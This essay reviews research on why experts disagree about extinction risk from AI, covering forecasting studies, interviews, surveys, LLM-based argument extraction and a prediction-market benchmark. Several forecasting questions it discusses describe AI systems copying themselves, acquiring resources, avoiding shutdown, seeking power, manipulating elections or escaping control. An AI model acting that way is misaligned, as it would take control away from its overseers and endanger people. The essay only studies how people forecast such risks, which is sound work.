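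Two people can also interpret the same question differently. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the 2023 report, gave the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a harmless program that technically meets the question's criteria. They will then give very different conditional forecasts, even though they might react the same way to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues think better wording can reduce this problem but not remove it.

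### What the numbers left out

For each question, participants gave the probability that the event, C, would happen and their probability of U if it did. The staff did not ask for the probability of U if C did not happen. They calculated it from the other answers:

P(U given not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts U at 20% and the chance of C at 35%, and would raise U to 28% if C happened:

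(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 0.157

If C did not happen, Alice's estimate should therefore fall to about 15.7%. Calculating this figure saves asking another question, but when C is likely, a small difference in her estimate of U given C can change the result greatly. Suppose Alice gave C an 80% chance, as the median concerned participant did for a rule requiring tests of AI models. If she said that C would raise U to 22%, the formula would put U at 12% without C. If she said 24%, it would give 4%, yet few people can distinguish 22% from 24% in ten minutes. If she said 26%, the formula would give an impossible negative probability. The institute dropped thirteen forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

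Reading the calculated figure back to the participant would catch some of these mistakes. Livermore's staff learned this when they showed their earthquake experts the curves implied by the experts' earlier answers.

The selection process also relied heavily on ten-minute answers, which could change a lot with more thought. Only one question appears under the same name in both the flash and the in-depth forecasts. It concerned two increasingly deadly events, which the institute called "escalating warning shots". The concerned group's median estimate of U was 25% at the start. In the ten-minute forecasts, the group's median probability for the warning shots was 9%, and its median estimate of U if they happened was 37%. After about an hour's thought, those medians were 5% and 17%, so the warning shots now appeared to lower the risk rather than raise it.

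With more time, people may have realized that such disasters would force governments to act. Some concerned participants gave a similar reason for expecting lower risk if METR found dangerous abilities. The new wording may also have changed some answers. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the change as a warning that the conditional forecasts may not be robust. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. One concerned participant put U at 90% if the two events happened, and another put it at 6%.

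This problem affects the whole list, because nobody spent an hour on at least 29 of the 33 flash questions. The staff used their own judgment to rule out more than 200 other ideas, without getting forecasts on them. In the seismic committee's procedure, analysts could put a disputed number into the hazard model and see whether it mattered before anyone spent a day arguing about it. The institute had no such model, so it had to guess which ideas were worth ten minutes of people's time and then ask them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that they may have missed the best cruxes and invite readers to suggest better ones.

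### How far the design can support conclusions

The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which made the gap much larger than it had been in the tournament, where the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's starting median was 250 times the skeptics'. Choosing people from the extremes makes sense for finding out what they disagree about, but it leaves out people with estimates of 2% or 5%, who may have found both cases partly convincing and could perhaps say what would persuade them toward either side.

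Selecting skeptics this way also made persuasion less likely. They had already been through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments and had still put the risk below 1%. Anyone the experts had persuaded in 2022 would not have qualified. The study can show that determined skeptics are hard to persuade, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical superforecaster would respond to the same eight weeks.

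The two groups differed in profession as well as opinion. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were domain experts. The institute noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email, and wondered whether personality played a part. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the stakes also differed, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. A study with concerned superforecasters and skeptical AI researchers on opposite teams could have helped separate the effects of opinion and profession.

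Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the domain experts in the concerned group, recommended the skeptics' reading, and supplied a speaker for the question sessions. This was a reasonable answer to McCluskey, since people who fund work on AI risk know who can explain it well. But it also means that the concerned group represents one network's views better than those of AI researchers in general. The study tested whether this network's case would persuade skeptics, and another group of worried experts might have made a different case.

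The study's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison group. The institute could have asked similar people for estimates in April and again at the end of May, without any calls or forum in between. Even a few of the tournament's other skeptics would have helped, and the institute already had their earlier forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss many limitations but not this one. A comparison group matters because thinking about a rare event can itself change someone's estimate. Morris notes that people often treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A skeptic who spent 80 hours on human extinction might therefore have raised their estimate even if no opponent's argument had persuaded them.

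OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks before the first calls, and politicians and the public were beginning to take notice. Several participants later attributed changes in their estimates to these events and not to the discussions. The institute could have separated the effect of the news from that of the calls by including a comparison group, whose members would have followed the same news.

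## Which cruxes the 2023 study found, and how far estimates moved

Over the two months of the study, the concerned group's median estimate of U fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because of the concerned group's drop. The concerned group's median was still 167 times the skeptical group's, down from 250 times at the start.

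Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, three of the six cited policy responses to AI risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination to slow AI research looked more likely after public attitudes had shifted. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and deciding that the EU and the US would probably adopt some helpful rules. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth moved some probability to outcomes in which AI takes over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. The discussions may have prompted some of this thinking, but they did not cause the policy responses or the shift in public attitudes.

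Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the group as a whole did not clearly become more worried. "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, also discusses the lack of movement in such debates.

The news provided an unplanned test of the conditional forecasts. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put U at 21% whether or not the US government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Yet some concerned participants cut their estimates substantially when policymakers had only begun to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers are inconsistent. The answers can perhaps be reconciled, since a change in public attitudes may be more informative than any single rule, but the discrepancy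 is a reason to be careful with people's predictions of what would change their minds.

### The main cruxes

The table shows nine of the questions, all with a 2030 deadline. For each group, it gives the median probability of a "yes" and the median estimates of U after a "yes" and after a "no".

| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: U if "yes" / "no" | Skeptical: chance of "yes" | Skeptical: U if "yes" / "no" |
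|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of U has halved | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
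| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| An AI intentionally changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| The computing power needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
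| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not be consistent with one another. In the sixth row, for example, both of the skeptics' conditional estimates are above their starting median of 0.10%, which would be impossible for a single consistent forecaster.

### The METR question

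The researchers also calculated each question's value of discrimination (VOD) for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. VOD is how much a question's answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates. A question that should narrow the gap is a convergent crux. The best one was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities in the table's first row. Either the ten-minute or the hour-long version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs. The runner-up, whether an AI would write improved AI software and deploy it without asking permission, was best for seven.

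Rosenberg and colleagues gauged the typical effect by looking at the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| U at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| U if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| U if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

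A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. They are more likely to get a "no", which would bring Yael closer to Blake. The researchers combined the two people's probabilities into a single 22% chance of a "yes" and reported that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%. Weighting the two gaps directly gives a slightly smaller reduction:

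0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

The difference probably arises because the researchers calculated the 5.35% on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. Either way, the best crux should close only about one point of the nearly 23-point gap.

The expected gap in points shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a "yes" is. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average without contradicting her current estimate, so by her forecasts the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a "yes" is only half as likely as she does, so by his forecasts she will probably have to lower her estimate, and the gap should shrink to 20.9 points.

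The question would therefore reduce disagreement more for a pair who differ strongly on what METR will find. Riley, a concerned participant, put U at 30% and the chance of a "yes" at 55%. Flint, a skeptic, put U at 1.1% and the chance of a "yes" at 1%. The researchers calculate that the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. The 5% figure describes the middle pair, while some other pairs would converge much more and others would diverge somewhat.

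Nearly all the skeptics thought that a "yes" would be a bad sign, and the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. But the median skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so the change has little effect on the expected gap. One skeptic, James, was unimpressed even by a "yes", because an AI might pass the test "only barely" and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some of the concerned participants thought a "yes" would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would take some comfort that somebody was testing well enough to find the danger.

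### Each group had different cruxes

To compare questions across the two groups, the researchers gave each question's VOI as a percent of maximum (POM), where 100% would be as informative as learning the answer to U itself. The skeptics' most informative question before 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried, with a median score of 1.15%. The concerned group's was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried, with 2.43%. Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. The concerned group would also learn a little from the superforecasters (0.43%), but the median skeptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers.

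Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is mainly deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. But such a crux does not identify that evidence. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, so when they considered whether its median superforecaster would become more worried, they were partly predicting their own views. A pair doing double crux can similarly find a crux that only restates their original disagreement.

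The groups' other cruxes reveal more about what worries them. Concerned participants would become much more worried if major powers went to war, and much less worried if someone found a theoretical solution to alignment. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, so they were interested in whether the technology to do it was likely to exist. They also wanted evidence of an AI actually seeking power. One of their better questions was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million because it had, for example, taken control of a bank account or tried to manipulate people.

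The researchers ranked questions by VOI and report no overlap between the two groups' top cruxes, apart from the parallel between the two questions about changing minds. If they had ranked questions by median POM, the METR question would have come second for the skeptics, at 0.90%, and fifth among the concerned group's questions for 2030, at 1.35%. The two groups therefore shared at least one fairly important crux, which was also the best convergent crux.

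These scores look very small partly because participants within a group disagreed about which questions mattered. The median score for each person's own best question was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For example, a concerned participant with a typical best question might put U at 25% now, at about 6% after a "yes" and at about 30% after a "no", with a 20% chance of a "yes". However, the true figures are probably lower, because choosing each person's highest score from more than 30 mostly hurried forecasts favors scores inflated by error.

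### Questions that would widen the gap

A divergent crux is a question whose answer should move two people's estimates further apart. The strongest was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. In the middle pair for this question, Riley put U at 30% and Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% after a "yes" and rise to 33.8% after a "no", while Claire's would not change in either case. Because both expected a "no", the gap between their estimates should grow from 30 points to about 33.

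Another divergent crux was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The lowest probability given by a concerned participant was 15%, and the highest given by a skeptic was 11.2%. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, with a median POM of 8.93%, but the skeptics' median was 0.02%. If such growth occurred, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimates of U, eight would lower them and four would not change them, with members of both groups on each side. Some thought that a boom would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was on the way.

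Among the concerned participants, six would become less worried after an economic boom and five would become more worried. Arguments about AI and economic growth are usually about whether the boom will happen, but resolving that question would not have shown whether these participants as a group should be more or less worried.

### Large updates and uninformative questions

VOI gives little weight to events that people consider very unlikely, even those that would greatly change their minds. The researchers therefore listed "red flags", events that would make people much more worried, and "green flags", which would reassure them. The skeptics' largest red flag was a pair of increasingly deadly disasters caused by AI. The median skeptic would raise U from 0.1% to 1.3% if both happened by 2030, but gave that only about a 0.2% chance. Their best green flag was a collapse in corporate investment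 in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level, which would halve their estimate to 0.05%.

One of the concerned group's green flags was a language model that could never describe violence, whatever a user typed, and was still good at other tasks. If someone built one and had a robust theoretical argument that it would never fail, the group's median estimate would fall to 8%. Few of the group cared about descriptions of violence, but several participants thought that anyone who could supply such an argument must have made great progress in understanding how language models work.

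A policymaker may find the skeptics' red flags more useful than the ranked cruxes, because these events would alarm even people who now think the risk is tiny. A government can decide in advance how it would respond to a disaster without expecting one.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average
- whether AI alone would write several published review articles and several bestselling apps
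- whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment
- whether AI would become a much higher priority for voters of one American party than the other
- whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources
- whether at least 40% of a panel from other fields, such as evolutionary biology, would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would behave this way

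More than half of each group thought the growth question had little to do with AI risk. Many also found 4% growth unsurprising, and one participant pointed out that the US had exceeded it in the late 1990s. Questions about AI's skill at coding and at solving new mathematical problems were little better as cruxes. The median skeptic thought a "yes" more likely on both than the median concerned participant did (70% against 65% for coding, and 20% against 10% for mathematics), but neither answer would change the median skeptic's estimate of U. The skeptics did not doubt AI progress in general, so faster progress on such tasks would not by itself persuade them.

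### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. The first was that participants had not engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. The researchers call the evidence against this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer because, although participants worked for many hours and could mostly summarize the other side's case, the researchers accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. They also ask whether smaller groups, more time and meetings in person would work better, so too little engagement could still explain part of the disagreement.

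The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, and they did. The median concerned participant thought the METR finding was 25 times as likely as the median skeptic did. But for this to explain the gap, the two sides would also have to give similar estimates of U once they knew what had happened. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary people, Alice, who puts U at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused transformative growth by 2030 and lower them to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree about U only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%.

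No question in the study came close to closing the gap between the two groups. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant would put U at 25% and the median skeptic at 1%. If it did not, the medians would be 22.8% and 0.10%. The researchers estimate that any single question could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They did not ask how participants would change their estimates if several surprising things happened together, so we can't add up the effects of separate questions to find how much all of them would explain.

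Longer-term expectations, the third hypothesis, seem to matter more. Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". Some skeptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, or that machines would be slow to master physical work. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

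The groups came closest to agreeing on the chance of a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the skeptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 (35%, against the skeptics' 7.6%). The skeptics put more of theirs later, with 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians, which need not sum to the median for the whole period.

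This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the total combines extinction with much less severe outcomes, and people can give similar totals while fearing different things. The groups' estimates of extinction remained far apart. For example, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse (4% against 2%).

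The date on which AI displaces humans also partly restates the disagreement, because someone who expects AI to remain subordinate until 2450 will give a low chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. But the survey gives a better idea of where the two groups' expectations diverge. Both groups expect very capable AI this century. The concerned group expects it to gain control soon afterward and probably to have dangerous goals, while the skeptics expect a long delay and see no strong reason why its goals should be dangerous.

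The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews. Skeptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and to expect slow change. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. One concerned participant, Teshi, used the term "default-success" for the skeptics' habit of counting the steps to extinction, and "default-failure" for the concerned group's habit of counting the steps to survival.

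This fits what participants wrote, but the researchers did not measure anyone's worldview separately from their views on AI. They inferred it mainly from comments and from whose changes of mind each group would trust. A worldview can also depend on checkable facts. Concerned participants often started from the idea that more intelligent species tend to wipe out less intelligent ones, and one lowered their estimate after learning more about how often this had happened.

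### Other reasons the cruxes might explain so little

Vox took the results to mean that the main disagreements are not about the next few years, which is bad news because near-term disagreements would be easier to settle than ones about how the world works. But short-range cruxes could also have scored badly because the participants had the wrong questions, 2030 was too early, or the two sides understood the questions differently.

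There is some evidence that the study used the wrong questions. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet the two questions that mentioned it directly had no value for the median participant. One concerned participant thought it was so easy to demonstrate that a demonstration would mean little. The METR question covered some of the same behavior in a more practical form and was one of the best. Other ideas might also have scored higher with better wording. The sample was too small to reliably distinguish many of the questions from one another, though both versions of the METR question ranked highly.

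Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people disagree strongly, probably no single question would bring them much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less. Their own example of Alice and Bob shows why this doesn't follow. Alice and Bob are far apart because they disagree about whether one event will happen, and they will stay far apart until they find out. There may be no such question for AI risk, but we can't infer that from how much people disagree.

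The 2030 deadline must have limited what the cruxes could explain. Many skeptics expected any serious danger from AI to come much later, so they would learn little from a few uneventful years. Low starting estimates were another limit, because someone who puts U at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more, however good the question is. The one question with a later deadline, on economic growth by 2070, was much more informative for the concerned group than any question for 2030. But it was nearly worthless to the median skeptic, and it widened the expected gap. This is only one example, but it suggests that extra time alone would not be enough.

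Different interpretations probably exaggerated some gaps. James pictured a "yes" from METR as an AI that barely passed, while a concerned participant may have pictured a much more capable one. Most participants also seem to have treated each event partly as a sign of what else had happened, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought, for example, that a new regulation would itself help. Researchers could test how much interpretation matters by giving both sides the same detailed account of a test result and asking for their estimates again.

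Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the answers to the question about alignment researchers. The question named five people and required three of them to say that their estimates had halved, so the two sides had little room to imagine different events. Nine skeptics answered, and seven said this event would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him and had not convinced him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

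## Surveys, interviews and language models as ways to find cruxes

The 2023 study took two months of paid work by 22 people, which few research groups can afford. But experts also explain their reasoning in interviews, surveys and podcasts, and language models can now read what they said or propose cruxes themselves. These methods can cover far more people or questions than a series of meetings, though each has drawbacks. In a meeting, someone can ask an expert whether changing their mind about one belief would change their estimate, while with most of the other methods researchers have to guess.

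### Interviewing experts one at a time

The closest substitute for a meeting is an interview in which researchers put that question to each expert separately. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause). Each person then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would significantly change their estimate.

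The answers form a tree because an expert can suppose that one event has happened and then name a later event that would matter in that case. The 10% rule can apply at each step. If the first event has a 10% chance, and the second has a 10% chance but only if the first happens, the second might be only 1% likely today. Someone asked for a simple list of important events would probably leave the second one out.

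The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with deadlines and rules. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, or keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event and said how a "yes" or a "no" would change their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty.

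They compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. The table shows the five best questions in each set, with the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

| From the interviews | Score | From the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | An effort to align superhuman AI succeeds | 0.28% |
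| AI takes away many people's assets, votes or other rights | 3.55% | A machine passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

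Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with deadlines between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The popular questions are not very hard to beat, because people choose questions on these platforms for many reasons and nobody had selected these ten for their bearing on extinction. Questions that one well-informed person had written in an afternoon specifically to bear on extinction would be harder to beat. Each score is also an average over only eight people, so one person's strong reaction could raise it a lot.

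The interviews showed that cruxes from one side can matter to the other even when the two sides haven't met. Most of the ideas came from experts who were very concerned about AI, while the superforecasters who scored them were relatively skeptical. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harms the most informative. The experts valued those too, along with questions about whether AI was aligned, which mattered less to the superforecasters. Concrete harms are therefore a good place to look for a crux both sides share. But because the experts answered different sets of questions from one another, this evidence is weaker than the 2023 study's comparison of 121 pairs.

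The method was also labor-intensive. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future and perhaps using language models for some of the work. The public can forecast ten of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that stays open until 2100.

### Beliefs that go together in a survey

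Surveys reach more people, but they usually ask what people believe, not what would change their minds. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Field used a language model to extract objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI experts, and reworded nine of the objections as statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

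Respondents said how well they knew various technical terms and rated their agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned no existential risk.

Field reports two clusters of opinion. People with the "controllable tool" view tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Safety researchers gave the statement about turning AI off an average rating of 1.29, while academics gave it 2.93.

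The clusters describe statements more than people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people must also have mixed views. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both if everyone answered both questions.

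Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less concerned, and suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program in which Field did the study, and they could account for some of the correlation.

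The random assignment of passages was the only part of the survey that could test whether information changes minds. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough for Field to conclude that the passages had an effect. The test was weak because the passages took under five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey. However, the skeptics in the 2023 study also barely changed their estimates after reading and discussing the case for concern for a median of 80 hours, so unfamiliarity does not explain their skepticism.

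About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that two beliefs can go together without either being a crux for the other. The belief that risks are overstated is also nearly the conclusion itself. The belief that we can turn AI off is a better candidate, but testing whether it is a crux would require asking respondents how they would change their estimates if they learned that it was false.

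### Disagreements extracted from podcasts

Experts who ignore surveys may still give long podcast interviews. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong describe PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs), a method for finding where speakers disagree even if they have never met. They applied it to almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent people in AI.

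PEEL uses three language models. Two do each task separately, and the third compares their work with the source and decides on the final version. The models first summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and add premises the speaker seems to have taken for granted. Next, they pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and look for premises that contradict each other. Finally, they decide which contradictions are "roots" and which would disappear if a root were settled.

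One pair consists of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The models found seven contradictions between them, of which three were roots:

- LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and modifying themselves until nobody can control them.
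- LeCun thinks people could use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance.
- LeCun points out that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that this history does not apply to a disaster from which nobody can recover.

Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and judged that 82% of them reached contradictory conclusions. Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts 26%, compared with 29% and 11% of all the premises in these arguments. Facts were 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, and value judgments were 11% of the root disagreements. In arguments about AI and jobs, forecasts accounted for almost half the root disagreements. Disagreements about whether AI companions can replace human relationships more often involved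 values, but there were too few of those arguments to be sure of the difference.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that PEEL gives observers "much of the same map" as an adversarial collaboration, and cite the 2023 study as the comparison. Both studies find that experts' disagreements about AI risk are mostly not about values. This agreement gives some support to both, since podcast guests are a very different sample. But the similarity is only general, and it is to be expected because most arguments about what AI will do by 2100 are bound to be about forecasts and causes.

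The 2023 study also measured how much each disagreement mattered. PEEL produces no probabilities, so it could not have shown how little of the gap even the best short-range crux would explain. Its test for a root also differs from the test for a crux. PEEL uses the models to check whether settling one contradiction would remove another, but not whether it would change the speaker's conclusion. Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive gradually and still think that nobody can control it forever. His first disagreement with LeCun may not even be a contradiction, because AI systems could emerge gradually and also keep modifying themselves.

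The small share of facts among the roots should also be interpreted with caution, because PEEL counts a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest relies on a test result that the other has never heard of, they have not contradicted each other, even if the result would change the second guest's mind. Comparing transcripts may miss this kind of difference, which a conversation between the guests would reveal.

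PEEL also has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, argued that fears that AI will cause human extinction are untestable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. PEEL labeled the first argument a fact and the second a value judgment. The burden of proof was one of the deepest differences between the two groups in the 2023 study, but PEEL's totals alone do not show how common arguments about evidence were.

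Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted from thirty summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the extraction was accurate, but the students had checked an earlier version on the same thirty summaries and found more problems, so the second check was not a fresh test. They also worked from the models' summaries, and did not check the later steps, in which the models are used to identify who contradicts whom.

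PEEL would be most useful before a meeting. Its list of contradictions between LeCun and Yampolskiy would give a facilitator three good questions to start with, and the two men could then say which answers, if any, would change their minds.

### Scoring a model's questions by market prices

Researchers can also ask a language model to propose cruxes, but they then need a way to judge its answers. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on world events. A price of 24 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens suggests that traders think the event is about 24% likely. If the price moves when a crux is answered, the answer presumably gave traders new information.

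The researchers chose 293 markets that had already closed, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency, weather and markets with little trading. For each one, they picked a period of up to 30 days and gave eight language models the same news articles from before it began. Each model had to write one question that would be answered within the period and be informative about the market's outcome. Another model then searched the news to see whether and when each question had been answered. Human checkers agreed with its answer and date in 92.6% of the cases they examined.

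One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models asked, in slightly different words, whether the police would arrest a suspect. When French authorities announced two arrests on October 25, the price rose from about 24% to 43%. The score for this change is measured in bits:

0.43 × log₂(0.43 ÷ 0.24) + 0.57 × log₂(0.57 ÷ 0.76) = 0.13

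The formula gives a higher score to a larger change in probability, whether up or down. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, traders have clearly learned something even though they are less certain of the result, and the formula gives the scandal 0.74 bits.

The researchers cannot know how the price would have moved if the police had arrested nobody, so they can't calculate the value of information of any one question. But if traders' prices are right on average, so that nobody can predict whether they will rise or fall, the average score over many questions equals the average value of information. Prices in the sample closely met this condition.

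Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.016 bits, which is about the score for a move from 50% to 57.5%. If a question's answer had come at a random hour in the period, its expected score would have been 0.007, about the score for a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the most informative hour with hindsight would have given 0.129, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%, though no model could be expected to foresee every surprise.

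Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also did better than random timing, scoring 0.014 and 0.013, but the other five models could not be distinguished from it. The lead of the top three is uncertain because the researchers did not adjust for testing eight models. With a standard adjustment, Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significantly ahead. Stronger models tended to write better questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between a model's score and a general index of its capability, though this rests on eight models.

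The low scores may partly reflect how the benchmark scores questions. DeepSeek V3.1 generated a question about whether a suspect in the Louvre case would be arrested and charged. Charges came four days after the arrests, when the price had already moved, so the question scored only 0.002 bits. A detective choosing what to ask on October 21 might have found the two questions almost equally useful. Similarly, 64% of all questions resolved "no" because the event had not happened by the deadline. Traders had been adjusting to its absence for weeks, so the price hardly moved on the last day.

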